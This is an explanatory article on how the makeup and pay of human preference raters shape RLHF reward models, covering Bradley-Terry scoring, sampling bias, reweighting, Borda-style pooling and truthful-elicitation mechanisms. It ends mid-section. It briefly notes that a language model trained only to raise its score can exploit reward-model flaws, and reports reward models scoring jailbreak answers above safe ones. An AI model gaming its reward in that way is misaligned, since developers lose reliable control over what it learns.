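# Crowdsourced preference raters: how who they are and what they are rewarded for shape learned models of human values

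## What preference raters do and how their answers become a model of values

A preference rater is a person who compares or scores an AI system's outputs, or judges moral choices, and whose answers developers use to train or test a model. In the most common task, the rater reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better response. These picks form a preference dataset. Developers train a reward model on the dataset to predict which response raters would prefer, then train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

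A reward model summarizes the choices of a particular group of raters, though people often treat it as a model of human values. These raters were recruited in a particular way and seldom gain anything by answering honestly. How well their choices match the values of a wider public depends on who they are and what they get for answering.

### From one comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a running example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. The models were asked whether they knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and the latest sources are worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

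Training uses the rater's choice but not the reason for it. The rater may have preferred the answer because it was correct, because it was longer, or because it included a polite caveat. The choice also doesn't measure absolute quality. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer one response (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but developers usually reduce the mark to a win or loss before training.

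The standard way to turn picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r, and sets the probability that a rater picks A over B at

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The log-odds of picking A over B equal r(A) − r(B), the difference between their scores. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the picks in the dataset most probable.

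Suppose that 100 raters see the two answers about South Africa and 75 pick Ramaphosa. The odds are 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so the Ramaphosa answer must score 1.10 higher than the Zuma answer. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1.10 and 0 fit as well as 101.10 and 100. Suppose raters also compare the Zuma answer with "I don't know", and 60 in 100 pick Zuma, which gives a difference of about 0.41. Although nobody compared the Ramaphosa answer with "I don't know", the model predicts that 82 in 100 raters would pick Ramaphosa, because the difference between those scores is 1.10 + 0.41, or about 1.50.

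Real datasets rarely hold a hundred picks on one pair, so the reward model has to generalize. Developers take a language model that already converts text into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, 12,288 in GPT-3) and replace its output layer with one that turns the list into a single score. After training on many different pairs, the reward model can score prompts and responses that no rater saw, so the raters' tastes affect scores well beyond the cases they judged. The formula also assumes that one common set of scores underlies all the picks, so it pools raters who disagree as if they were interchangeable.

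The last step changes the language model itself. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because a model trained only to raise its score can exploit flaws in the reward model instead of writing better answers. Liu and colleagues give an exact formula for the ideal result. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/τ), where r is the reward model's score and τ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

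Under this formula, a weak penalty (a small τ) turns a majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. If the starting model is equally likely to give the Ramaphosa answer and the Zuma answer, then with τ = 1 the trained model gives them at 3 to 1, exactly the raters' split. With τ = 0.5 the odds become 9 to 1, and with τ = 0.1 they become about 59,000 to 1. Nobody would object to this on a question of fact, but on a question of values, the views of a quarter of the raters would nearly disappear from the output. In practice, training only approximates the formula, but the effect is in the same direction.

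Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO inverts the closed-form result that gives the ideal probabilities in terms of the scores. This expresses the scores in terms of the language model's probabilities, so developers can fit the model to the raters' picks in one step. DPO uses the same comparisons and, in its standard form, the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it doesn't fix problems with the raters.

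### Who does the rating

Some raters are unpaid volunteers. For example, visitors to Arena, a public website formerly known as Chatbot Arena, compare two models' answers and vote for one or declare a tie. Other raters are gig workers, who sign up with an online platform and earn money for each task they finish.

Contractors work for longer stretches, often through a data vendor and under detailed written instructions. Lambert describes a smaller contract of this kind, worth about $500,000 for six weeks of work. The data arrives weekly, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early deliveries than of later ones. Lambert reports that professional workforces like these now generate the datasets for the most popular language models. Finally, ordinary users click a thumbs-up or choose between two responses while doing something else. Anthropic's transparency hub lists user feedback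 and bug reports among the data that may go into training.

None of these arrangements pays raters specifically for truthful answers. Gig workers are paid for finishing tasks, contractors have a client to satisfy, and volunteers and users answer for their own reasons. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists as open questions whether judgments people make as a job carry over to the people who later use the product, and whether paid and volunteer raters differ.

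The target population is the group of people whose values a model is supposed to represent. For a chatbot released worldwide, that could mean its users or everyone its answers affect. Most rater pools are convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to recruit or chose to take part. Sampling bias is the error that arises when the people sampled answer differently from the target population. Collecting more answers from the same source does not remove it. If 60% of the target population prefer blunt answers, but only 40% of the kind of people who sign up do, increasing the number of raters from a hundred to a million will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be centered on 40%.

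### What a rating is supposed to be

Whether a lopsided pool of raters is a problem depends on what the raters are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a rater may play and argues that developers often fail to say which one they have in mind.

Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, who cannot judge every case themselves. The OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, wrote in 2022 that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They tested how often applicants agreed with the researchers' own rankings, applied a soft cut-off at 75% agreement on one screening test, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Raters used this way don't need to be representative, and a pool that resembles the company's staff may even stand in for the designers better.

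In the evidence role, raters tell the designers something the designers do not already know. If that is a fact, such as whether a stated dose of medicine is correct, the raters' expertise matters more than whether the pool mirrors the population. A pool that looks for harms needs variety, because people often notice harms to their own group that outsiders miss, but it need not mirror the population either. If the evidence concerns attitudes, such as whether most people find a song lyric offensive, the raters are like poll respondents, and the proportions of different groups in the pool matter directly. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 RLHF work in the evidence category because its researchers "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit" when judging helpfulness and harmlessness.

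When raters serve as an authority, they settle a question instead of informing someone else's answer to it. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A lone rater has no such authority, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to be bound by the result. The group's right to decide then comes from its representativeness, so a skewed pool has no right to bind anyone, even if its answers happen to match public opinion. Statisticians can sometimes correct a skewed poll by giving some respondents more weight, but it is much less clear that weighting can give raters a right to decide.

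The choice of role also affects how developers should treat disagreement, which Coyne works out for each case:

| Role | Who belongs in the pool | What disagreement means | What to train on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Noise | Usually the majority pick |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Somebody is mistaken | Usually the majority pick |
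| Evidence about attitudes | A sample that mirrors the population, or good judges of its views | Part of the finding | The share on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | A dispute to settle fairly | Open to argument, with majority rule as a starting point |

Combining roles can defeat the purpose of each. A company that removes raters for disagreeing with its staff cannot also present the rest as the voice of the public, because their authority would depend on judging independently of the company. Instructions can also leave the raters' role unclear. The InstructGPT team asked raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could read this as a question about company policy, personal opinion or community standards. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why raters often agree so little, but nobody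 has yet tested this by varying the instructions. The classification of past projects rests mostly on what research teams wrote about their methods, so it cannot show what raters thought they were doing.

There are respectable arguments for extension. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks, and if it openly follows its own judgment, it remains responsible for the results. The drawback is that a handful of designers decide for everybody else. Coyne would let designers set matters of tone, poll the community about offensiveness, and hand political controversies to a representative body. A company that follows the extension model cannot consistently call the result a measure of human values. That description commits it to treating raters' answers either as evidence about attitudes or as authoritative, and in both cases sampling bias is a serious defect.

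### Human preference data in 2026

AI feedback has taken over part of the raters' work. A language model compares the two responses, and developers train on its choices because they are cheaper. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of a human-labelled example at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic one at 1 to 2 cents. They trained three small language models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, spending the same amount on each type of data. At budgets from $100 to $1,000, human data never outperformed synthetic data. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 human examples, human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never matched synthetic data on summarization.

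In those results, another AI judge rated quality. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task by hand. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. The judge was therefore about as close to each researcher as they were to each other. But two researchers are a very small sample of the public, and the experiment measured the return on a budget, so it doesn't show whose values the cheaper data reflect.

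That question remains when AI provides the feedback. In Constitutional AI, a language model applies written principles to responses. The designers choose the principles, and the model interprets them based on the text it learned from. Coyne reads this as a mixture of extension with evidence or authority. In a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen for its representativeness picks the principles, so the problem of whom to recruit arises again when the principles are chosen.

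Leading developers still use human raters. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that workers from data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. The one-paragraph passage gives no numbers, countries or demographic details. The card describes the aim of post-training as behavior in line with the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote. That aim sounds closer to extending Anthropic's own values than to surveying the public. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, synthetic data, and data from vendors and "experienced professionals", but does not describe the people who compare outputs.

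This reticence is widespread. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure and found that the average had fallen from 58 to about 40 in a year, with training data among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall may reflect a stricter test, since the researchers made several indicators harder to meet (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, project website, 2025). One indicator covers the pay, location and legal protection of the workers who produce training data. A company could meet it in full without disclosing the workers' age, education or politics, so outsiders still could not tell how closely they resemble any target population. Lambert adds that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preferences in the latest models, and that many new teams avoid collecting human data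 altogether.

Human raters have kept more of their role in testing than in training. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) acknowledges that AI feedback is cheaper and easier to collect, but suggests that some human feedback may remain important for achieving, or at least evaluating, alignment with human values. Among the reward-model benchmarks listed in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), HREF, SCAN-HPD and HelpSteer3 treat the majority vote of human raters as the right answer, and LitBench counts upvotes. A skewed pool of raters can therefore distort benchmarks as well as training data. Companies also pay for tests based on human comparisons. Lambert notes that Arena reached about $100 million in annualized revenue in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell these tests.

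## Sampling theory: what a model learns from the wrong mix of raters

Suppose a target population has two equal-sized groups, A and B, and a chatbot can answer some question with response x or response y. If 80% of group A and 30% of group B prefer x, then 55% of the whole population prefers x. A Bradley-Terry model of everyone's choices would therefore give x a score 0.20 higher than y's (the natural logarithm of 55/45).

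A company cannot ask everybody, so suppose it recruits raters through a website that attracts four members of B for every member of A. Among these raters, the share preferring x is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40%. The reward model now scores x 0.41 below y, which puts the two responses in the wrong order. Every rater reported a real preference, so the whole error comes from the mix of raters.

The error is 15 percentage points because A's share of the pool is off by 30 points and the groups' preferences differ by 50 points, and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If 75% of B preferred x, the error from the same pool would be only 1.5 points. In the original example, x loses its lead once A's share of the pool falls below 40%.

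Collecting more answers makes the wrong ranking more certain. The chance that a majority picks x is about 2% with 100 raters from this website and less than one in a billion with 1,000.

Whether 40% is a mistake depends on the target population. If the company wants to represent its users, and only 35% of them belong to A, then 47.5% of the target population prefers x, and y should rank higher. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim to match human preferences means little unless it specifies whose preferences it means. They also show how an average can mislead. Suppose two equal groups prefer an option at 80% and 20%, and a model predicts 20% and 80%. The model's overall figure of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

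The arithmetic so far assumes that a reward model learns the split among its raters accurately. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that a widely downloaded reward model was less accurate on contested questions. Three annotators estimated, for 150 pairs of responses, how many people in ten would prefer each response. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 where the prompt had a single correct answer, and at 0.57 where several answers could be correct. One likely reason is that preference datasets usually contain one person's pick for each pair, so the training data seldom shows a split. The test was small, and it compared the model with three people's guesses about the public, not a poll. Still, errors in learning the split probably add to sampling errors on contested questions.

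### How training enlarges the error

A weak drift penalty (a small τ) exaggerates the raters' majority preference, even if that majority exists only because the pool is skewed. If the starting model gives x and y equally often, the trained model's odds of giving x rather than y are e^(gap/τ), where the gap is x's score minus y's. The table shows how often the trained model gives x.

| Penalty strength τ | Scores from the whole population | Scores from the skewed pool |
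|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 2% |

At τ = 0.1, a 15-point error in the raters' split becomes an 86-point error in the chatbot's behavior, and in this example any τ below 1 enlarges the error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow when developers optimize a language model against it.

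Starting with a model that usually gives the right response offers limited protection. If the model gave x 90% of the time, training on the skewed pool at τ = 0.1 would still reduce that to 13.5%.

Taking a majority vote among raters before training can add to the problem. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this and discard the split as noise. Suppose panels of five raters from the skewed pool vote on x and y. Although 40% of the raters prefer x, only 32% of the panels choose it, and the score gap widens from −0.41 to −0.77. At τ = 0.1 the chatbot would then give x about once in 2,100 answers.

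### How many random raters a pool is worth

Real pools differ from the public in many ways at once, and nobody has recorded most of them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula that covers all of them together:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average answer among the people who took part, minus the average in the whole population. f is the fraction of the population that took part. σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is about 0.5 when people split fairly evenly between two options. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and the answer. It is zero if people who prefer x are as likely to take part as everyone else, and negative if they are less likely to.

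Meng's formula follows from a few lines of algebra. Give each person in the population a number R, which is 1 for those who took part and 0 for the rest. The participants' average differs from the population's by the covariance of R with the answer, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. The algebra doesn't depend on how people came to take part, so the formula holds for a random sample, a volunteer website and a contractor's workforce. It does require that the recorded answers are what people really think.

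If 10,000 raters come from a target population of 200 million, then f is 0.00005 and the middle term is about 141. With a ρ of only 0.001, the error is 0.001 × 141 × 0.5, or about 7 percentage points. A random sample of about 50 people would typically have the same error, so the effective sample size is about 50 rather than 10,000. In general, it is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ². The usual margin of error, calculated from the number of raters alone, would be plus or minus 1 point.

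A correlation of 0.001 is too small to notice in ordinary life. If the skewed pool in the two-group example had 10,000 raters from a population of 200 million, its correlation would be about −0.002, which is enough to reverse the ranking and make the pool worth about 11 random raters.

Random sampling works well because it keeps ρ tiny, at around one divided by the square root of the population, or 0.00007 in this case. Meng compares it to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough if the pot is well stirred, whatever its size. When the sample isn't random, the size of the population matters. With ρ at 0.001, 10,000 raters would be worth about 5,000 random ones if the population were 2 million, but only about 50 if it were 200 million. To be equally accurate, a developer that claims to represent the whole world therefore needs far more raters, or a far smaller ρ, than one that claims to represent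 a town.

Recruiting more raters increases f and shrinks the middle term, but this reduces the error only if ρ stays the same. If the skewed pool grew from 10,000 raters to a million and kept four members of B for every member of A, the error would stay at 15 points. The middle term would fall from 141 to 14, but ρ would offset this by growing tenfold, from −0.002 to −0.02. The pool would still be about as accurate as 11 random raters.

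A sample of 99% of the population can hardly be far off. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post about Meng's result, warns against assuming the same of samples that are merely big. By Meng's calculation, with a correlation of 0.05, answers from half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, would be worth no more than answers from 400 randomly chosen voters.

Meng found evidence of such correlations in the 2016 US presidential election. Using the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump. All the polls in the last weeks of the campaign together may have reached, at a rough guess, 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With that correlation, their answers would be about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample. As the theory predicts, the more voters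 a state had, the further, on average, the actual Trump vote lay outside the survey's margin of error.

Meng could estimate ρ because the election produced a count of votes. A sample provides no direct information about its own ρ, because it includes no nonparticipants to compare with the people who took part. There is no equivalent count of how the whole public would choose between two chatbot responses, so a developer that wants to know its error has to pay for a separate, much better sample, at least for some of the questions.

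### Reweighting, its cost and its assumption

Developers can reweight a preference dataset, as pollsters reweight a lopsided sample, if they know which group each rater belongs to. A rater's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool, and each pick counts in training in proportion to its rater's weight. In the two-group example, members of A get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and members of B get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted share preferring x is 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.3 = 0.55, which returns the score gap to +0.20 and corrects the ranking.

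The correction reduces precision because a fifth of the raters now determine half of the result. The usual estimate of the effective sample size, as a fraction of the original, is 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here CV² is 0.5625, so the effective sample is 64% of the original, and 10,000 raters give the same precision as 6,400 equally weighted raters. The loss grows quickly as a group becomes scarcer. If members of A made up 5% of the pool, the effective sample would be 19% of the original, and at 1% it would be 4%. If the pool had no members of A, weighting could not correct for their absence.

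The weighted version of Meng's formula contains the same trade-off. In this example, if the weights leave ρ unchanged, they multiply the error by 1.25, so they help only if they cut ρ by more than a fifth. Under the assumptions made so far, they cut it to about zero, which greatly reduces the error.

One of those assumptions is that, within each group, the people who join answer like the people who don't. Suppose that 80% of A prefer x, as before, but only 60% of the A members who sign up do, perhaps because the website attracts the younger ones. The share preferring x in the raw pool is now 0.36. Weighting raises it to 0.45, which is closer to the true 0.55 but still below one half. At τ = 0.1, the trained chatbot would give x 12% of the time instead of 88%.

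No analysis of the raters' picks can detect this mistake, because the picks would look the same in a population where 60% of all A members do prefer x. In that population, the true share is 0.45 and the weighted answer is correct. A demographic table wouldn't help either, since the weighted pool has A and B in the right proportions.

Weighting on more traits can reduce this error. If age explains why the A members who join are unusual, weighting on age as well as group will fix the error, as long as some older A members join. But suppose that A is half young people, 60% of whom prefer x, and half older people, all of whom prefer x. If only young members join, no weighting can make the sample represent the older half. Weighting on more traits also leaves fewer raters in each cell. Ten yes-or-no traits divide a population into 1,024 cells, which leaves about ten raters per cell in a pool of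 10,000. Wu and Bodhwani note that estimates for finer groups may rest on far fewer respondents.

Ideally, each person's weight is one divided by their probability of joining. Meng points out that nobody knows these probabilities for self-selected data, and that the results are very sensitive to errors in them. Someone whose estimated probability is 1 in 10,000 gets ten times the weight of someone at 1 in 1,000, so one bad estimate can give a single rater a great deal of influence.

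A lopsided pool of raters is still worth weighting, because weighting often reduces the error, as it did here even when its assumption failed. But the corrected figure deserves less trust than its precision suggests, because weighting has failed to fix some errors in opt-in polls. Tests on real reward models are a better guide than the arithmetic to how well weighting works.

### What pooling does with many responses

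With only two responses, the reward model's ranking follows the majority. A real preference dataset contains many responses, and the model has to combine all the comparisons into one list of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model of pooled picks ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of winning against the others.

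Halpern and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores rank responses by their actual average win rates. At those scores, the model's predicted average win rate for each response must equal the actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering that response's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher actual one.

The rule can overturn a majority even when the pool is perfect. Suppose a third response, z, joins the example:

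| | Group A | Group B | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer x to y | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Prefer x to z | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Prefer y to z | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The Borda count of x is the average of 55% and 60%, or 57.5%. For y it is the average of 45% and 80%, or 62.5%. The reward model therefore scores y about 0.14 higher than x, and predicts that 46% of people prefer x to y when 55% do. Both groups like y better than z, while x divides them. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors widely acceptable responses over divisive ones, and that critics think it rewards blandness. Whether that is a good rule is reasonably debatable, but developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model adopt something close to it even if they don't intend to.

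The result also depends on which responses are in the dataset. Without z, x wins. With several paraphrases of z, y's lead grows, although nobody's opinion has changed. This matters because language models write most of the responses and tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies. Like the reweighting of raters, it depends on a judgment, in this case about which responses count as similar.

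The Borda count does not reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from the information and 20% gain 20 points, including it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points, but it loses the vote. Better recruitment would not change the outcome if 80% of the target population is high-income. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

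The proof of the Borda result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can set each response's score independently. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

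### When groups rate different comparisons

The assumption about random pairs matters most for the mix of raters. If each group rates different comparisons, the reward model compares responses judged by different people as if one public had judged them all.

Suppose a pool is exactly half A and half B, with the preferences in the table above, and nobody compares x with y directly. If members of A compare x with z and members of B compare y with z, x beats z in 90% of comparisons and y beats z in 80%. The model then predicts that 69% of people would prefer x to y. If the groups swap tasks, with the same people and opinions, x beats z in only 30% of comparisons and y still beats z in 80%, so the model predicts that 10% would prefer x to y. The true figure is 55%, and even in group B it is 30%. Weighting by group cannot help, because each group already has its proper share of the pool.

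This pattern arises unplanned when people choose their own questions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that users' unstated aims affect both the prompts they write and the feedback they give. Suppose programmers like short answers and mostly ask about code, while everyone else likes long answers and mostly asks about other things. A reward model may learn that questions about code call for short answers. It will then score short answers higher even when beginners ask about code and would prefer a full explanation.

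The way response pairs are chosen can make the trained model worse for users, even when a new random user judges each pair. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared the average benefit users could get from the best possible model with what they get from the trained one. If the two responses in each pair are independent random draws, and no penalty holds the model near its starting point, the ratio has a ceiling that depends on how consistently people pick the response they like better. If some responses tend to appear together, the ratio for RLHF has no ceiling, and Gölz and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the Borda result to this case. They constructed these worst cases for a proof, so the cases are weak evidence about typical data. However, Arena's pairs are not independent draws, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, and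 Gölz and colleagues consider this a reason for concern about its rankings.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on real data, using Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset. Raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both sets has no information about which standard applied to which pair. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness picks scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 52% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness picks did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on everything scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Here the raters' instructions differed, rather than the raters themselves, but in both cases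 the reward model has no information about why the picks conflict.

As a remedy, they propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that people, or standards, disagree. When they judged each response by the bottom of its range, one version of the model scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time instead of 32%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Because the model is trained on the same picks, this method can detect disagreement among the people in the pool but not the views of people who never joined.

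Developers can prevent part of the problem when they collect the data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* recommends that they control the relevant factors instead of taking whatever feedback comes in. In the three-response example, they could assign comparisons to raters at random and collect equal numbers for all three pairs. The model would then predict that 46% of people prefer x to y. The remaining 9-point error would come from the voting rule, not from who rated which pair.

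## Incentive theory: when honest answers pay

Meng's formula measures the error that comes from who takes part, assuming that they all answer honestly. But raters may gain nothing by making an effort or by reporting the preference they actually hold. If they care how the finished model behaves, they may even gain by exaggerating.

Suppose a platform pays 50 cents per comparison. A rater who spends three minutes reading both responses earns $10 an hour, and one who glances at them for 15 seconds earns $120. Flat pay therefore rewards haste. It has no effect on honesty, because a rater who has formed a preference earns the same for reporting the opposite. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016) similarly note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that online reviewers rewarded merely for taking part may not answer carefully, or even meaningfully.

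On factual tasks, a developer can mix in questions with known answers and pay raters for answering them correctly. Value judgments have no answer key, and if the developer writes one anyway, raters earn money by guessing the developer's opinion. That may suit a company that wants raters to stand in for its designers, but it defeats the purpose of a survey of what the public values.

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that connects what people report to what they get. Rawat (2026) argues in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that developers elicit feedback through a mechanism rather than passively observing it. Under a truthful mechanism, a rater's best strategy is to answer honestly.

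### Paying for agreement

When there is no answer key, the easiest substitute is another rater's answer. Under a rule called output agreement, a rater earns a bonus for matching a randomly chosen peer. If 30% of raters prefer response x and 70% prefer y, a rater who prefers x would match a peer 30% of the time by answering honestly and 70% of the time by lying.

If every supporter of x follows this incentive, a 70–30 split becomes a unanimous vote for y, and the data contain no record that 30% of raters prefer x. In a Bradley-Terry model, the honest split gives y a lead of 0.85 over x, while a unanimous vote puts no upper limit on the lead.

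*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) states that output agreement is truthful when every rater, whatever their answer, thinks a peer is more likely to hold that answer than any other. With two possible answers, raters on both sides must believe they are in the majority. That is plausible if raters differ only through occasional slips, but not if they know they hold an unpopular view.

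Quality control can create the same incentive unintentionally. In a common technique called expectation-maximization, a developer estimates the right answer from everyone's reports, then gives more weight to raters whose reports lie close to the estimate. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) show that raters can increase their weight by siding with the majority, whether or not the majority is accurate.

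### Peer prediction

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a remedy called peer prediction. The developer pays a rater according to how well their answer predicts a peer's answer, rather than whether the two match. The method uses a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by stating what they really believe.

Suppose everyone, including the developer, expects about 30% of raters to prefer x to y, but nobody is sure. A rater's own preference is then evidence about what other raters prefer. Someone who prefers x raises their estimate to 44%, and someone who prefers y lowers it to 24%.

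The developer doesn't ask for these estimates, but works them out from the answer. If a rater chooses x, the developer enters a forecast of 44% that a peer will also choose x. If the rater chooses y, the forecast is 24%. The developer then looks at one peer's answer and pays a dollar minus the squared error of the forecast. If the forecast was 44% and the peer chose x, the rater gets 1 − (1 − 0.44)², or about 69 cents. If the peer chose y, the rater gets 1 − 0.44², or about 81 cents. With an honest peer, the average payments are:

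| | Rater reports x | Rater reports y |
|---|---|---|
| Rater prefers x | 75.4 cents | 71.4 cents |
| Rater prefers y | 77.8 cents | 81.8 cents |

Honesty pays 4 cents more in both rows. Supporters of x still expect most peers to choose y. But if they reported y, the developer would enter a forecast of 24% on their behalf, which they believe is too low.

The method depends on the gap between 44% and 24%. If a rater's taste carried no information about other people's, both forecasts would be 30% and both answers would pay the same. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (2017) calls answers that meet this requirement "stochastically relevant".

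Peer prediction can also reward effort, though in this example the reward is tiny. A rater who reads every comparison and answers honestly averages 79.8 cents, while one who reads nothing and always reports y averages 78.6 cents. A developer would have to make the payments many times larger for the 1.2-cent difference to compensate raters for three minutes of reading.

Raters can earn even more if they all cheat in the same way. If everybody always reports y, each rater earns 94 cents, and anyone who switches to x earns 81. Always reporting y is therefore a second equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by deviating alone. Kong and colleagues show that a developer can modify peer prediction, partly through the choice of scoring rule, so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium.

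The numbers 44% and 24% are harder to supply, because the original method requires the developer to know in advance how one rater's answer relates to another's. A company comparing new chatbot responses would not know this.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this requirement by asking each rater to say which response they prefer and also predict what percentage of raters will choose each one. The developer scores both answers.

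The score for the preference is the logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by its average predicted share. If 40% of raters choose x and the average prediction was 25%, everyone who chose x scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The other 60% chose y, which was predicted to get 75%, so they score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Although more people chose y, x scores higher because it was more common than predicted.

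The prediction score rewards accuracy. For each answer, the developer takes the logarithm of the predicted share divided by the actual share, multiplies it by the actual share, and adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero, and a prediction of 25% and 75% scores about −0.05 here.

Raters choose before they know which answer will turn out to be surprisingly common, so the method works only if they expect that answer to be their own. The beliefs from the peer prediction example show why they would. A supporter of x expects 44% of raters to choose x. They also expect supporters of x to predict 44% and the other 56% of raters to predict 24%, which makes the average prediction about 33%. The supporter of x therefore expects to score ln(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29, by choosing x, and about −0.18 by choosing y. By the same reasoning, a supporter of y expects about 0.07 for choosing y and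 −0.18 for choosing x. These figures treat the raters' best guesses as certain. Each side believes that the other underestimates how many raters share its view, so even raters who know they are in a minority expect to score higher by answering honestly.

Prelec's proof assumes enough raters that one person's report barely changes the shares. It also assumes that raters want the highest average score and share a prior, meaning they would all make the same predictions if they had the same tastes. *Collective Revelation* illustrates this with a question about red and white wine. In the theory, each person's preference is like the result of an independent coin toss, and everyone has the same information about the coin.

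Real raters have different information. A rater who prefers y might know from friends that x is more popular than most people realize. If this rater expects 40% to choose x and the average prediction to be 25%, a lie would score 0.47 and an honest answer −0.22. Members of a small group will often be in this position on questions about their own group, because they know its opinions better than outsiders do.

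### When raters care about more than the average

Peer prediction and the truth serum make honesty the best choice on average, which is enough for a rater who is neutral about risk. But many payment schemes give raters reason to care about more than their average score. For example, a platform may pay a bonus only to raters who score above a cut-off, or rehire only those who reach a minimum score.

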